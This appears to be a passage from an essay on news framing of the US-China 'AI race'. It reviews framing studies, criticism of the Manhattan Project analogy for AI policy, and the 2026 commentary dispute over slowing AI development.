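Georgetown's CSET studied a much larger sample of AI news, annotating 10,000 articles from LexisNexis for its first study of the "AI Competition" frame. In *Mainframes*, the French and Russian governments were the foreign institutions most often connected with using the frame to motivate people. The companies most often associated with it came from the United States, Japan, Finland, India and China. Governments with little chance of leading in AI can evidently find talk of a race useful too, perhaps to win support for spending.

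CSET's *Contending Frames* extended the search to English-language articles published from 2012 to 2020 by American national newspapers, newswires and trade publications. It compared the competition frame with others, including an "Economic Gold Rush" frame, of which it counted 670 instances, and tracked which outlets, authors and organisations were associated with each. The period ended two years before ChatGPT's release, so the study describes the coverage that the later dispute grew out of.

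*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared 3,055 articles from the *Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. The study combined reading by hand with software that identified the people, countries and companies in each text and matched its vocabulary to a dictionary of frames. This makes a large sample manageable, but matching words to a dictionary can't easily distinguish writers who accept a frame from those who attack it. For example, Lovely's headline "China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race" could be counted as arms-race coverage even though it criticizes that frame.

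*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to dictionary methods and adds that they ignore how a story is built. The study instead extracted the moral of each news story and compared the morals across world regions. News about AI was more cautionary in North America than elsewhere, and this slant was strongly associated with the region's general tendency towards negative news.

That finding is consistent with the first table, in which four of the six articles don't mention loss of control, because a story can be cautionary without being about the dangers of AI itself. "China may get there first" is also a warning, and a reader who takes it seriously will want AI development to go faster.

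The Reynolds Journalism Institute at the University of Missouri compares reports on the AI race with "horse race" coverage of elections, which focuses on who is ahead. Research on elections has found that such coverage tends to exaggerate the strengths of the leaders and the weaknesses of those behind, and leaves voters less informed. The institute sees the same exaggeration in coverage of rival AI developers, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article on how Apple "fell behind in the AI arms race". In the dispute over AGI, the equivalent mistake is to report whether China is catching up without asking what goal it is pursuing.

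In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) notes that talk of an AI race, particularly between the United States and China, had grown over the previous five years despite warnings that it was needlessly polarising and undermined the safe development of AI. She connects this talk with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric. A reporter who asks for evidence of what the Chinese government is doing is less likely to rely on assumptions about Chinese people in general.

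### The atomic bomb as a comparison

All five headlines in the first table contain the word "Manhattan". Reporters were right to repeat the comparison, since the commission had made it, but it encourages readers to assume that there is a race and that somebody has to win it. The Manhattan Project had a wartime enemy and a definite product, and most Americans remember it as a success.

Lovely and Krietzberg both repeated a social media remark that it was telling that the commission had not called for an Apollo project. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued at length for the Apollo model because it drew on the whole of society and had a broader focus. But they agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital. Apollo was also a race against a communist rival, so their proposal would change how the country competed without questioning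 whether it should compete.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons writes that the nuclear analogy has prevailed over at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. In her subtitle, she describes such analogies as "steering AI policy off course". She notes that a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas releasing an AI model kills people only if others later misuse it. She quotes two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to publicly releasing a powerful system that anyone can use and improve.

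Gibbons does find the analogy useful for thinking about the power of single individuals. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with one person holding it, and in some other nuclear states more than one person makes the decision. Nobody has to approve an AI company's decision to release a model in quite that way. Gibbons concludes from a close look at the comparison that the US government needs "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas the commission used it to support nearly the opposite.

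The historian Adam Tooze objects that the analogy makes the present look better than it is. In a *Financial Times* column that Al Bayan, a newspaper in Dubai, published in Arabic on 4 October 2026, he writes that mentioning Los Alamos creates urgency and drama but also reassures people, who picture brilliant scientists with troubled consciences helping to defeat fascism. He points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the risk of human extinction arrived only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. He therefore considers the later arms race a better nuclear comparison for the extinction risk from AI, and thinks Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove* captured that race best.

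Tooze's main point is that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-led industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of the private businesses behind search engines and online advertising. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street and risky debt. As a result, he argues, business executives with enormous conflicts of interest are making the decisions. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, ran the column four days later and put the passage on AI's private origins under the picture.

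A month before the commission's report, former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the main actors, inventions and investments in AI were in the private sector. He still argued for a larger role for his old department. An essay from the media company CAFE contrasted the Manhattan Project with the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI research platform. The wartime government owned the bomb it had paid for, but the terms on which private partners may profit from Genesis were still undecided.

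In his column, Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. That is just under $100 billion a year, or very roughly $200 billion in today's money. Four American technology companies announced plans to spend about three times that yearly amount on AI in 2026.

Tooze's own column shows that he overstates the contrast in one respect. Much of the nuclear money went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that it would keep paying. AI companies that warn about China when they want public money or looser rules are using a similar tactic.

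The Manhattan Project is also a precedent for fear of a rival that was not really racing. Robert Furman, who ran its foreign intelligence, recalled in an interview that Krietzberg quotes that the project "was built on fear: fear that the enemy had the bomb". That fear was reasonable at the start, since German physicists were among the best in the world and nobody could safely assume they would fail. But Germany's programme had lost much of its funding by 1942, and by 1944 the evidence was clear that it had made no progress. The Americans carried on anyway, which shows how hard a crash programme can be to stop once the reason for it has gone.

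Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published an opinion article comparing the atomic scientists who raised concerns during World War II with the AI researchers who were among the first to warn about their own technology. Wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. AI researchers have been able to resign and speak to reporters, which might be much harder inside a classified national project.

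In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked how the United States would use a lead of a year or two. It could sabotage Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Gwern thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany had no bomb. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

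### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress in September 2026, much of the commentary was about his motives. Tooze described an immediate suspicion that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were spreading fear to get regulations that would protect a fragile monopoly. Karpf also drew attention to Anthropic's commercial lead. Commentators were asking who would gain from the proposal. Reuters had touched on that question in 2024 only by mentioning Helberg's job with Palantir. But a company can gain from a policy that also benefits everyone else, so the answer doesn't settle whether AI should slow down.

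The race with China got less attention in that argument, partly because both sides took it for granted. Leavy, who attacked the slowdown, and Amodei, who proposed it, both feared a Chinese lead. Their shared premise was also easier to defend than Helberg's. Helberg had made a claim about China's intentions, whereas an opponent of a slowdown in 2026 only had to argue that Chinese companies were close enough to overtake the Americans. A reporter could use published rankings, in which a Chinese model had come third in August, to check how close the companies were, but not whether China was aiming for AGI.

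Journalists tested that claim more closely than in 2024, but mostly in features and commentary, and often before the September dispute began. Yi-Ling Liu traced how American companies had promoted the idea of a race. In late 2025, The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* quoted *The Economist*'s view that China was running a "different kind of strategic race". It also quoted Karson Elmgren of RAND, who said the Chinese government cared more about "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading". This short round-up gave general readers the doubt that was missing from the first Reuters story, although its headline was still about who was winning.
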